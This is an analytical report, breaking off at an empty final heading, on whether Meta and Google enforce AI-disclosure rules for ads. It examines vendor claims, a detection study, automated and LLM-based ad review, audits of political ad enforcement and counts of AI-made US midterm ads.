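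Meta may not apply the C2PA standard reliably even to output from its own AI tools. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta created to review its content decisions, expressed concern at reports that Meta was applying the standard inconsistently to this material and properly labeling only a portion of it. The Board was discussing posts rather than ads, and Meta's ad tools could work better. But Meta says that not all ads using its generative features will carry the label, because the rollout is still under way.

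According to Rijo, TikTok introduced a label for creators' AI-generated videos in September 2023. In May 2024 it became the first video platform to read C2PA records and label imported videos automatically, two years before Meta announced similar detection for ads.

### Whether platforms reject unlabeled AI ads

Marketing companies often tell advertisers that Meta rejects any AI-made ad without a label. Storrito, which sells a tool for scheduling Instagram Stories, reports in *Meta Rejects AI-Generated Ads Without Proper Disclosure* that "undisclosed AI content" accounted for 14% of all ad rejections in early 2026, the third-largest category. Chamberlain adds in *Meta Ads Policy Update 2026* that the advertiser's account receives a policy strike.

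Meta's published rules threaten to reject ads over a missing AI declaration in the policy on ads about social issues, elections and politics, and the threat concerns the depictions listed there. When Meta detects third-party AI in an ad, the only stated result is a label. A mattress company, for example, can upload a picture made with AI without declaring it, and should expect at most a label in a menu.

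The 14% figure has no clear source either. Storrito doesn't cite one, Chamberlain calls the figure an estimate, and ContentGrip's *Meta's branded content and disclosure rules just changed* credits it to AuditSocials rather than Meta. ContentGrip also reports that since March 2026 advertisers have had to declare third-party AI manually when setting up a commercial campaign. However, Meta's US help page, which is more recent, still requires this declaration only for political ads.

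Common Thread Collective's *Meta's Mandatory AI Ad Labels Are Live* (2026) gives two accounts of how Meta treats undisclosed AI content in ads. The marketing agency first warns that such content is "an active reason for ad rejection", but later explains that if Meta detects a third-party tool, it adds the label and doesn't automatically reject the ad. The second account matches Meta's own.

In May 2026 another vendor, groas (2026), gave a similar warning about Google, writing that failing to label AI-made ads could lead to disapproval, account warnings or policy strikes. But Google didn't introduce its general label setting until July, and it still doesn't require a label on every AI-made ad.

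The vendors' advice may do little harm to advertisers, since disclosing too much only adds a notice to the ad, but it could badly mislead anyone judging whether platform rules govern AI. If Meta really rejected undeclared AI ads on that scale, it would be regulating commercial advertising strictly. Its published policy is much weaker, and an advertiser whose AI-made ad fails review should first look for another reason, such as a misleading health claim.

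### Resemble AI's scan of Meta ads

A study published on October 22, 2026 suggests that advertisers rarely mention AI voluntarily. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting synthetic media, scanned 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram ads. Its software flagged 3,379 of them, about 9%, as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of the flagged files came with advertiser-written text that mentioned AI.

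Resemble collected the ads in September 2026 by searching Meta's Ad Library for the names of 509 companies, including Temu, Wayfair and Lufthansa. It counted a file as AI if its own product, Resemble Detect, marked it "Fake". It then labeled most of the flagged files by style and subject. Of these, 70% were photoreal, meaning they were made to pass as real photographs or footage, and 46% showed a person.

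Resemble's searches by name returned many ads besides the companies' own, including ads from retailers, affiliates and scam pages that used a brand as bait. It sorted these into separate groups and based its figures for the brands themselves on 28,463 files from 389 companies. The total of 3,379 therefore doesn't show how often well-known brands use AI.

Resemble has a commercial interest in finding undisclosed AI, and it advertises its detection models on the last page of the study. It describes every rate as "a floor" because it scanned the main collection for visual signs only. Among ads for nine betting, prediction-market and crypto brands, where it also checked the sound, it found 62 of 142 fakes through audio alone, so the main collection probably contains cloned voices that Resemble missed.

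Detection errors can also inflate the 9% rate. If the software wrongly flagged just 2% of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 flagged files would be real photographs and videos. Thousands of AI-made files would still remain, with almost no mention of AI in their ad copy, so the finding about ad copy is much more reliable than the 9% rate.

Meta puts its "AI info" label in places such as the "About this ad" menu, not in the ad copy. Resemble's figures wouldn't count that label as a mention of AI, so some of the 3,377 files without a mention may have carried one. Many advertisers also had no duty to mention AI. New York's law, described in Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026), covers certain digitally created images of people, and more than half of the flagged files that Resemble sorted by subject showed no person. The study measures how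 often advertisers choose to mention AI in their ad copy, not how often they break a rule.

Resemble also checked 971 files for provenance metadata and found none. If those files had no metadata when advertisers uploaded them, Meta's main published method of detecting third-party AI would have found nothing in them. But Resemble checked copies from the Ad Library, and platforms often compress and re-save the files they receive, which can strip out metadata. Meta may therefore have received metadata that was missing from the copies. Researchers could settle this by uploading ads with intact C2PA records and then checking both the menu and the archived copy.

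Resemble couldn't establish where most of the ads had run because Meta removes US commercial ads from its public Ad Library once they stop running, though it archives political ads for years. If the mattress company ran its ad in New York for two weeks without the required notice, a researcher who searched the library a month later would not find it.

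## How automated review decides on an ad

When an advertiser wants a deepfake to pass as genuine, a platform's AI rule has an effect only if ad review notices what the advertiser did not disclose.

### From submission to decision

Review begins when an advertiser submits an ad and restarts after every edit. Google reviews paused ads in the same way as active ones, so a campaign can get a video approved days before running it. The web page the ad links to must be finished before the review, because Google checks that too.

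Google considers the account's past violations as well as the ad itself, according to its *How automation is used in content moderation*. Google's *What happens if you violate our policies* also lists user complaints, consumer reviews and regulators' warnings as evidence. Meta examines an ad's images, video, text, targeting and linked page, and separately assesses the advertiser's account and Facebook Page. Neither company's list of what it reviews mentions sound. Both presumably check a video's soundtrack, but an outsider can't tell how closely they would examine a cloned voice laid over genuine footage.

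Software decides ordinary cases alone. Google trains its models on the decisions of human reviewers. The models block ads they identify as violations and pass harder cases, such as those that depend on the context of the ad or account, to trained staff. Google then uses the staff's decisions as new training data. Google (2025) gave this account to clarify its process.

Software trained on reviewers' past decisions will probably do worst on violations that reviewers have rarely seen. Google must have a huge number of decisions on miracle diet pills and far fewer on invented speeches by governors.

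Research on working ad-review systems describes the stages in more detail. In *ARGUS* (2026), an initial screen rejects some ads immediately. A larger model then compares the remaining ads with established and newly introduced policies, and people check a sample. *RAVEN* (2025) describes a system for video ads that also locates violations within the video. People check random samples of running ads and make the final decision when an advertiser appeals. Sampling works well for problems that thousands of ads share, but it is very unlikely to catch a single deepfake that runs for three days.

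An advertiser whose ad fails review can change the ad or contest the decision. Google's *Fix a disapproved ad or appeal a policy decision* describes both routes, and Meta offers a similar choice. Meta treats an edited ad as new and reviews it from the beginning.

Human reviewers may have less say in appeals than they once did. In 2021, Social Media Today reported, Facebook said it relied on human reviewers more for repeat reviews than for first reviews, but was looking for ways to automate repeat reviews too. Meta now says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it doesn't say the same about rejected ads.

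Platforms also punish accounts, partly because checking ads one at a time favors advertisers who keep trying. Wallace, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, write that bad advertisers submit many similar ads in the hope that some will get through. If review stopped 90% of violating ads and each decision were independent, an advertiser who submitted ten versions of a violating ad would have a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Decisions on similar ads are not independent, so the true chance is probably lower, but still much higher than for a single ad.

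Google issues strikes for repeated violations, up to three per policy, before it suspends the account. It then suspends related accounts, such as those that share a payment method, and any new ones the advertiser opens. Wallace and colleagues tested a model that evaluates the advertiser as a whole from its ads, websites and targeting. This helps against an advertiser whose entire business is suspicious, but much less against an established super PAC with an ordinary record and one fabricated video.

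### Language models in ad review

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that can follow written instructions, and many can also interpret images. They suit ad review because they can apply a policy written in ordinary language, whereas an older classifier needs thousands of labeled examples.

Cost at first limited the use of large language models (LLMs) in ad review. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) reports that Google researchers judged it impractical to run LLMs on every image ad. They filtered out duplicates and ads unlikely to break the policy, grouped similar ads, and had the LLM review one ad from each group. The system then applied that decision to the whole group. The researchers tested this on Google's policy against sexual content, where pictures that look alike usually deserve the same decision. The method seems less suited to deepfakes, because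 a genuine video of a senator and a manipulated copy can look almost identical.

*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that compares images with written descriptions of what a policy forbids. LLMs and human experts write the descriptions. A separate model converts the descriptions and each new image into lists of numbers, which are close together when a description fits an image. If an image is close enough to a description of forbidden content, the system treats this as a sign of a violation. When a policy changes, staff can revise the descriptions instead of labeling a new set of images.

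An automated system that judges what a picture shows can enforce a rule against nudity or guns. A rule on synthetic content also depends on where the picture came from and whether the event in it happened. For example, the description "a governor accepting an envelope" fits both a real photograph and a fake one.

By 2026 both companies described LLMs as central to enforcement. In April, Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* credited Gemini models with better detection in 2025. The models use the ad's content and signals such as account age and campaign patterns. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads instantly and blocking harmful ones at submission. Responsive Search Ads are text ads that Google assembles from headlines and descriptions the advertiser supplies, so they rarely raise deepfake concerns. Google planned to extend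 instant review to more formats in 2026.

Google also reported that it caught more than 99% of policy-violating ads before they ran, but it doesn't explain how it accounted for violating ads it never found. Suppose a platform finds 1,000 violating ads in a year, 990 of them before they run, and another 500 run unnoticed. It could truthfully report that it caught 99% of the violations it knew about before they ran, although review stopped only 66% of all violating ads. Google may have estimated the number of violating ads it missed by sampling, which would make its figure much more informative. It also reports an 80% fall in incorrect account suspensions but doesn't give the number before or after.

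In March, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a gradual move to more advanced AI systems. Meta said it would switch only where the new systems consistently outperformed its existing ones. In early tests, one new system found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The announcement covers content enforcement generally and doesn't discuss ad review. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut its use of outside moderation firms.

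Three months later, press reports described a faster change. Meta had already moved about half of its human review requests to LLMs and planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), the plan covers ads as well as posts. MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) reports that in October, Meta was introducing an LLM trained to find ads that look harmless but covertly direct people to illegal content.

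Meta says that its LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes Guardian interviews in which some employees called the move to LLMs a "mess". They said that the systems remove posts they shouldn't and struggle with nuance, especially outside English. These accounts mostly concern posts rather than ads, and employees whose colleagues have lost their jobs are not neutral. But Meta's averages could be accurate even if the systems perform poorly in particular languages or policy areas.

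Neither company's announcements give separate error rates for political ads or synthetic content. The announcements also don't state how certain the software must be before it rejects an ad, or what share of ads people review. These figures therefore don't show whether review enforces the AI rules well.

### Recognizing an undeclared political deepfake

Suppose an unknown group buys a Facebook ad in which a governor appears to confess to taking bribes. The group files it as an ordinary commercial ad and declares nothing. To enforce its rule on AI in political ads, Meta has to recognize both that the ad is political and that the video is synthetic. If it recognizes only one of these, the outcome depends on which one.

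- If Meta recognizes only that the ad is political, it can reject it because the group hasn't completed the authorization process or added a "paid for by" notice. The group could then complete those steps and submit the same video again, still without mentioning AI.
- If Meta recognizes only that AI made the video, it adds an "AI info" label to the menu behind the ad. The ad runs as a commercial one, and in the United States it disappears from the public Ad Library when it stops.
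- If Meta recognizes neither, the ad runs like any other.

Two reasonably good detectors can perform poorly when both must be right about the same ad. If Meta recognized 80% of political ads as political and 60% of synthetic videos as synthetic, it would recognize both in only 48% of political ads with synthetic video, assuming the errors were unrelated. These rates are invented, since Meta publishes neither.

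Ads from most candidates and large super PACs are easier to review, because these advertisers register as political and file their ads in the right category, so only the video needs checking. Google is in the same position when a verified election advertiser leaves the "Altered or synthetic content" box unticked.

Many genuine videos have no declaration, provenance metadata or watermark, so the platform can infer little when all three are missing. A classifier then has to estimate from the pictures and sound whether AI made the video. Compression can hide the traces it relies on, and a new generator may leave traces that the classifier was never trained to find. Even a correct estimate may not settle whether the rule applies. On either platform, an advertiser must declare a fabricated confession but not an AI-generated sunset behind a candidate's name. A person or another model still has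 to judge whether the video realistically shows an event that never took place.

A reviewer who follows the state's news could suspect that a video of the governor confessing to bribery was fake, even if it looked perfect, because a real confession would have been widely reported. An LLM with access to recent news might make the same inference. Neither Google nor Meta says whether its review uses news in this way.

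### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 ads and 10,000 of them (1%) break a rule. Its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

In a hypothetical batch of 1 million ads, 10,000 break a rule. A classifier correctly flags 9,000 of them and misses 1,000. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 990,000 permitted ads, which is 19,800. Only about 31% of the 28,800 flagged ads break the rule, because permitted ads are so much more common than violating ones.

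Undeclared political deepfakes are surely rarer than one ad in a hundred. If one ad in a thousand broke the rule, the same classifier would flag 900 ads correctly and 19,980 wrongly, so only about 4% of its flags would be right.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss more violations. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

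| Threshold | Violating ads caught | Violating ads missed | Permitted ads flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,950 | 59% |
| Middle | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Low | 9,700 | 300 | 49,500 | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 2,000 more violating ads but wrongly flags 14,850 more permitted ones, or about seven for each additional violating ad caught. Lowering it from middle to low wrongly flags about 42 for each. Each time, fewer violating ads reach viewers, but advertisers face more delays and rejections, which can be serious for a small campaign in the last week before a vote.

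The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the platform does next. If it only adds a label in a menu, a low threshold for flagging does little harm, although too many mistaken labels would teach viewers to ignore them. If it rejects the ad, it has good reason to be more cautious. Meta blocked ads for suspected fraud only when its systems were 95% certain, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), a summary of reporting on internal documents. Undeclared political deepfakes are a difficult case because Meta says it rejects them, but a flag for one is likely to be wrong.

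Platforms can remove many of the wrong flags by checking flagged ads a second time. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each of the 28,800 flags, the work would take 960 hours, or a full work week for 24 people. An LLM could do it instead. If it confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 10% of the wrong ones, 8,100 correct and 1,980 wrong flags would remain, so about 80% would be right. However, the platform would miss another 900 violating ads. The second check also adds little if both systems make the same mistakes, such as misjudging the same retouched photograph.

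To know which row of the table it is in, a platform needs to estimate how many violating ads exist, including those its systems miss. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a method in which an LLM labels a sample of content against the policy. The platform compares the LLM's labels with the majority view of three human reviewers before it publishes a measurement internally. The LLM came within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. Human labels are themselves an imperfect standard, since the majority view of three people differed measurably from a single reviewer's.

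Review errors are harder to measure for synthetic content. People can usually agree on whether an ad shows a cigarette, but a reviewer may be unable to tell by looking whether a video is real. To measure how often it misses deepfakes, a platform would need another way to establish which videos are fake, such as asking the advertiser for the original footage.

### Independent tests of review

Outside researchers have tested political ad review in two ways. Some submit their own ads and record the decisions, while others collect ads that have already run and judge whether the platform classified them correctly.

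In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) audited how Google and Facebook reviewed ads during the 2018 US midterm elections. Their software generated ads that varied in subject, targeting and political leaning, and volunteers with different characteristics posted 477 of them on the two platforms. Some of the ads were for government websites and civic events unrelated to an election, which tested for false positives. Google made no mistakes. Facebook wrongly prohibited 4.2% of all the ads and 17.5% of those for government websites. The researchers found no evidence of political bias in the errors.

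Facebook's rule at that time covered "issues of national importance" as well as candidates, which may explain part of the difference, because a broad rule leaves more ads near its boundary. Meta's definition of a political ad is still broader than Google's, so Meta probably still has more of these close cases to review.

The second method can find ads that review missed. For *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues built a browser extension that copied the ads shown to volunteers in their Facebook feeds. Between March and October 2018, 715 active users, nearly all in Brazil, supplied 239,000 ads. The researchers trained a classifier on the text of ads that people had labeled as political or not. It caught 78% of the political ads at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the nonpolitical ones.

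Silva and colleagues ran this classifier on 38,000 Portuguese-language ads from the official campaign period and identified 835, or about 2%, as political. None of these carried Facebook's official election tag, because the extension didn't collect tagged ads. The exact count is uncertain, since a 1% error rate alone would wrongly flag about 370 ads. The researchers' broader conclusion that Facebook was relying on political advertisers to identify themselves, and that some didn't, is still reasonable.

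*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat et al., 2022), the largest study of this kind, analyzed 33.8 million ads from about 215,000 advertisers who had run political ads to measure how well Facebook caught undeclared political ads. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more of these ads than it detected. In the United States, 55% of the ads it did flag were not political. The base-rate arithmetic predicts that most flags will be wrong when a violation is rare, but Facebook also missed more ads than it caught. Adjusting the threshold could not have fixed both problems, so Facebook needed a better classifier or more human review.

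The companies have since replaced the systems described in these three studies, at least in part, with LLMs, so the studies are useful mainly as history and as designs that researchers could repeat.

Campaign groups have repeatedly run a simpler test, in which they submit ads that break the rules and withdraw them before anyone sees them. In August 2022, before Brazil's presidential election, Global Witness submitted ten ads in Portuguese containing blatant election disinformation. It posted them from outside Brazil, through an account without the authorization Meta requires for election ads. Meta eventually approved all ten. It first rejected one, which gave Indigenous voters the wrong election date, under its political ads policy, but approved it six days later without explanation, although Global Witness had not appealed or changed the ad.

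The group later ran a follow-up on Facebook and YouTube and reported that both were still approving such ads. Meta objected that Global Witness's tests used a very small sample. The objection is fair against any precise estimate but weaker against the general finding. If Meta's review had even a 50% chance of stopping each ad, independently of the others, the chance of its accepting all ten would have been about one in a thousand.

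A repeat test in 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted despite the change in technology. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes 15 Portuguese-language ads that Amnesty submitted to Facebook before the October election, aimed only at Brazilians of voting age. OECD's *Facebook's AI Fails to Block Electoral Disinformation Ads in Brazil* (2026) reports that 14 of them contained electoral disinformation. Facebook accepted more than half of the disinformation ads, and Amnesty made sure that none went live. Amnesty International USA's *Brazil* (2026) adds that Facebook flagged the others but didn't reject them outright for disinformation.

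This last detail matters for the two-step problem because software can stop a false political ad for a procedural reason without detecting that its content is false. An advertiser who then completes the missing procedure may get the same ad through.

This acceptance rate is lower than the earlier ten out of ten, but the two groups wrote different ads, so the difference doesn't establish that review improved. The sample of 14 ads is also too small to estimate the true acceptance rate precisely. Both tests measured only the decision before launch. Meta can review an ad again once it is running, and some of these ads might have been removed after users reported them, though possibly after reaching many voters.

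Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found systemic failures in how social media platforms handled political ads during Hungary's election in April 2026. Google and Meta refuse all political ads in the European Union, so they only have to recognize that an ad is political, and the platforms apparently still often failed to do this.

All of these audits concern political ads or the truth of an ad's claims, not the AI rules. An audit of the AI rules could use the method of Matias and colleagues, in which software generates ads that differ in one respect at a time. Researchers could submit the same fabricated scene of a consenting actor playing a candidate with and without its provenance metadata, with and without a declaration, and from authorized and unauthorized accounts. They would also need to submit genuine footage to count how often the platform wrongly treated it as AI-made.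 A few hundred ads would be enough to show which signals the review uses, and the researchers would need to withdraw each ad before it ran.

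## How much AI in political ads goes undeclared

Test ads can show that a platform's review lets violations through, but to measure how often real campaigns break the AI rules, researchers have to start from ads that campaigns ran. They need to find AI-made ads without relying on advertisers' declarations, decide which of them a platform's rule covers, and check whether those ads had the platform's label and a matching entry in its ad archive. They lose some ads at each stage.

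### Where researchers lose ads

Deepfakes of well-known politicians are the easiest AI-made ads to find, because they look odd and their targets often complain. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a group of political scientists that tracks US election advertising, gives the example of an ad in the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. The project's co-director, Michael Franz, says the group catches obvious deepfakes like this one but misses subtler uses of AI. A campaign might generate a handshake instead of buying stock footage of one, and few viewers would notice.

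Software can help detect AI content, though usually only from particular generators. In June 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, posted an image of what looked like a female version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reports that Google's Gemini identified most or all of the image as made or edited with Google AI, presumably by reading the image's SynthID watermark.

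Researchers then have to establish where each ad ran and whether the platform's rule covers it. Google's and Meta's rules don't apply to an ad that ran only on broadcast television. If the ad ran online, researchers have to judge its content. PolitiFact examined clips in which Talarico reads out posts from X, and found that the posts were real but the clips were fake. Both companies' rules should cover such clips, since a real person appears to do something he did not do, but a researcher who checked only the words would find nothing false. The generated handshake could need a declaration on Meta but be exempt on Google as inconsequential, so researchers need a separate list of covered ads for each platform.

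AI labels are harder to check on Google than on Meta. Google's in-stream label isn't part of the video file, so a researcher has to see the ad while it is running, whereas declarations to Meta should still be in the Ad Library later.

The platforms' own counts of declared and rejected ads can't fill these gaps, because they leave out undeclared deepfakes that review missed. These ads matter most for a compliance rate.

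Rejections are also nearly invisible from outside. An ad that Meta rejects before launch never enters the Ad Library, because it never ran. If the campaign then declares the AI and resubmits the ad, the archive entry looks the same as if the campaign had declared it from the start. The archive would therefore look much the same whether Meta had rejected hundreds of undeclared deepfakes in 2026 or none. Outsiders would learn of a rejection mainly if Meta or the advertiser publicized it.

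### What the Wesleyan Media Project counted

The best available count of AI-made political ads in the United States is Wesleyan's. In 2026 it published running totals during the midterm campaign:

| Date of count | Ads identified | Estimated spending | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 73% |

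The October total appears in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the ads ran in 34 states and that the group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle.

Wesleyan's researchers built the list by following news reports of AI-made ads, searching for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and confirming ads that their coders flagged as likely to contain AI. They also took identifications and spending estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. The list includes ads "generated or enhanced" with AI, a broader category than the realistic depictions that the platforms' rules cover.

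After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total, crediting the journalism institute Poynter. Deck doesn't name Wesleyan, but the figure seems to continue Wesleyan's series, because Deck describes it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and $187 million is about 3,700 times Wesleyan's 2024 figure of $50,000.

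Deck also reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, but that figure is probably their share of spending. In the October count, Republican advertisers accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). To move from 81% to 90% of all ads in a month, Republican groups would have had to release about 200 more AI-made ads while nobody else released any.

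Even $187 million is a small part of campaign advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total ad spending for the cycle above $7 billion in late October. AdImpact estimated more than $10 billion, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). On either figure, the AI-made ads on Wesleyan's October list accounted for 1% to 2% of the spending.

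The true share is higher, because Wesleyan counted only the ads it could identify. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least weekly. Much of that use is writing and data analysis, which the platforms' ad rules don't cover, but some AI-generated material surely appears in ads unnoticed.

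Researchers could estimate how many ads they missed if they kept their sources separate. Suppose news reports identified 100 AI-made ads, coders working independently identified 80, and 40 ads were on both lists. The coders found 40% of the ads the reporters found. If they were equally good at finding the rest, their 80 ads would be 40% of a total of 200. The two lists together contain 140 ads, so 60 would be missing. In practice, both would tend to find the same blatant deepfakes, so the true total would be higher than 200. Wesleyan's May and September releases don't break down the ads by source, so nobody can make this calculation from them.

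### What the share without a disclaimer means

The share of ads with no AI disclaimer rose from about half in May to nearly three quarters in October. Based on the rounded percentages, about 51 of the 164 ads in September had a disclaimer, compared with about 59 of the 220 in October. Only about 8 of the 56 ads added in the five weeks between those counts had one, so roughly 85% did not.

Campaigns may have become less willing to disclose AI as it became common, but the way the ads were collected could also explain some of the rise. Wesleyan's coders had only just started work in May, so the early list relied more on news reports and on searches for disclaimers. Those searches find only ads that disclose AI, so the early list would have included too many of them. As the coders caught up, they would have added ads that used AI without disclosing it. Both explanations could be true, and the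 published figures don't show how much each contributed.

The same bias suggests that the October figure of 73% is too low for AI-made political ads as a whole, because researchers can easily find ads that disclose their use of AI but have to suspect the others. If Wesleyan had found every ad with a disclaimer but only half of those without one, the true share without a disclaimer would be about 85%.

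Ads that didn't disclose their use of AI also cost more, averaging about $550,000 each in September compared with about $350,000 for ads that did. Ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the list but 78% of the spending, so the advertisers who left it out were not mainly small campaigns that didn't know the rules.

However, none of these percentages measures compliance with Google's or Meta's rules. The first reason is that the ads didn't all run on Google or Meta. Wesleyan counts ads on broadcast television, streaming television and online. Its streaming category includes smart TV apps such as YouTube and Hulu, so it mixes ads that Google's rule covers with ads that it doesn't. Its online category includes Snapchat and X as well as Google and Meta. An ad may also have run in several of these places, each with different rules.

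The other reason is that Wesleyan looks for a disclaimer in the ad, while the platforms require advertisers to declare AI use to the company. Wesleyan would list an ad as having no disclaimer if the advertiser ticked Google's box and left Google to add the label, and as disclosed if the video had an AI disclaimer but the advertiser never told Meta.

The share of AI-made ads that broke a platform's rule could therefore be far below 73% or above it. As a hypothetical example, if 60 of 100 ads without a disclaimer ran on Google, Google's rule covered 45 of those, and the advertisers ticked the box for 30 of the 45, only 15 of the 100 would have broken Google's rule. A researcher would need the real figures for each platform before using Wesleyan's percentage as evidence against that platform.

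The presence of a disclaimer is also a crude measure of whether viewers learn that an ad uses AI. Ken Paxton's attack ad showing Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis has a notice at the bottom of the screen that AI generated "certain video content", but Dale Leal reports that it appears only at the 20-second mark. Online viewers who skip the ad before then never see the notice, yet the ad counts as disclosed. If the ad ran in a format for which Google requires the advertiser's own notice to be "clear and conspicuous", a reviewer could reasonably find that this one comes too late.

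### Searching the platforms' archives

The ad archives are hard to search for digitally altered ads, though they may be a better starting point than television because they contain only ads that the platforms carried. For a 2025 article published by the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, Scott Babwah Brennen, Zeve Sanderson and Cristina de la Puerta had to look through Meta's and Google's archives by hand because they couldn't automate the search, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). They ended up with only a small sample.

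Searching a political ad archive by hand turns up few ads that used AI in a way the rules cover. If one ad in a thousand did, a researcher who spent a minute on each of 10,000 entries would work for about 167 hours and find about ten. The rate is hypothetical, but random browsing would be slow at any plausible rate in an archive with millions of entries. Searching only declared ads would be quicker but would miss the undeclared ones.

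Brennen and colleagues also noted that Google and Meta both collect data on the use of AI in ads. The obstacle is therefore partly that the companies choose what people can search for in their archives. If they published a downloadable list of declared ads, researchers could compare it with an independent list such as Wesleyan's. They could then investigate why an ad on Wesleyan's list that ran on Meta was missing from Meta's list.

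Researchers could do much of this now by starting from known AI-made ads and looking up their sponsors in the archives. The number of ads is manageable, since Wesleyan added 56 in the five weeks to October 11, or about three every two days. Someone who checked each ad on the day Wesleyan identified it could have recorded Meta's archive entry and, while the ad was still running, Google's label. Checking 220 ads this way would give a compliance rate for the more visible deepfakes, though not for the subtler uses of AI that Wesleyan misses.

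### What candidates disclose outside paid ads

Gueorguieva and colleagues used detection software to look for AI in what campaigns publish themselves. They listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general and mayor between 2023 and 2025. They then collected the text and images they could find on the candidates' campaign websites and X accounts, along with 2,076 campaign emails. Their results help to show whether campaigns disclose AI when no platform asks them to, but they don't measure compliance with the ad rules because the study didn't cover paid ads or video.

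The researchers' software flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-made. Detected AI rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. Challengers used more of it than incumbents, whose average score was about 20% lower. Only one website disclosed that it contained AI-generated content. The researchers also checked 505 posts on X with flagged images and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform.

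The figure for text is more reliable than the one for images. The researchers ran the text through Pangram, a commercial detector that rarely flagged human writing in independent evaluations. For images they used a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4-mini, and tested it on 340 images that an earlier study had labeled, half of them as AI-made. The model disagreed with 21.7% of the labels. Most of its errors were AI-made images that it missed, but 5.2% of the 340 images were false positives, so it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the 170 labeled as not AI-made.

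At that error rate, the model would have flagged about 10% of the campaigns' images even if no campaign had used AI. It flagged 6.1%, so it must have made mistakes less often on campaign images than in the test, but there is no way to tell from the study how many of the flagged images were AI-made. The absence of disclosure on the 505 posts is therefore weaker evidence of undeclared AI use than it looks, because some of those images may be ordinary photographs.

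Campaigns' expense reports were a poor substitute for detecting AI in ads. The researchers found 129 candidates who had reported spending on AI tools, mostly for contacting voters or logistics. Only four had paid for tools that can generate images or other media. The reports would not show candidates who used free tools or whose consultants used AI.

### Whether state laws reduce AI use

Gueorguieva and colleagues also compared candidates in states with and without laws on AI in elections, and reported the result in three ways that seem to conflict.

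- The abstract states that candidates in states with such laws do not produce measurably less AI content than candidates elsewhere.
- The main analysis of the laws finds no overall difference but finds less AI content among federal candidates who ran under one.
- A separate statistical model finds slightly more AI content under the laws, by about 6% where the state requires disclosure and 15% where it prohibits deceptive content.

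Much of the conflict arises because the analyses make different comparisons. The model that finds more AI content relates each candidate's score to several features, including party, funding and the presence of a law. It allows for differences between states, but states where campaigns adopted AI early may also have regulated it early. The main analysis compares the change in candidates' AI use after their state's law took effect with the change among candidates in other states over the same period. This is a better way to look for an effect because it removes lasting differences between states.

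In the main analysis, the estimate for all candidates is −0.018 on a transformed scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023. The interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no effect. For federal candidates the estimate is −0.035, with an interval from −0.064 to −0.005. That interval barely excludes zero, and the federal result is the only clear difference among four comparisons (all candidates, federal, state and municipal), so it could be due to chance. The researchers caution that their results do not show that the laws changed anyone's behavior.

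The study could find no effect even if campaigns obeyed the laws. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and many allow it if the campaign discloses it. The study would count an AI-generated campaign logo, for example, though these laws don't forbid it. Testing whether the laws work would require identifying the deceptive content and checking whether it carried the required disclosure. The researchers chose not to do this because it would have meant deciding case by case what was deceptive.

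### Platform and state enforcement

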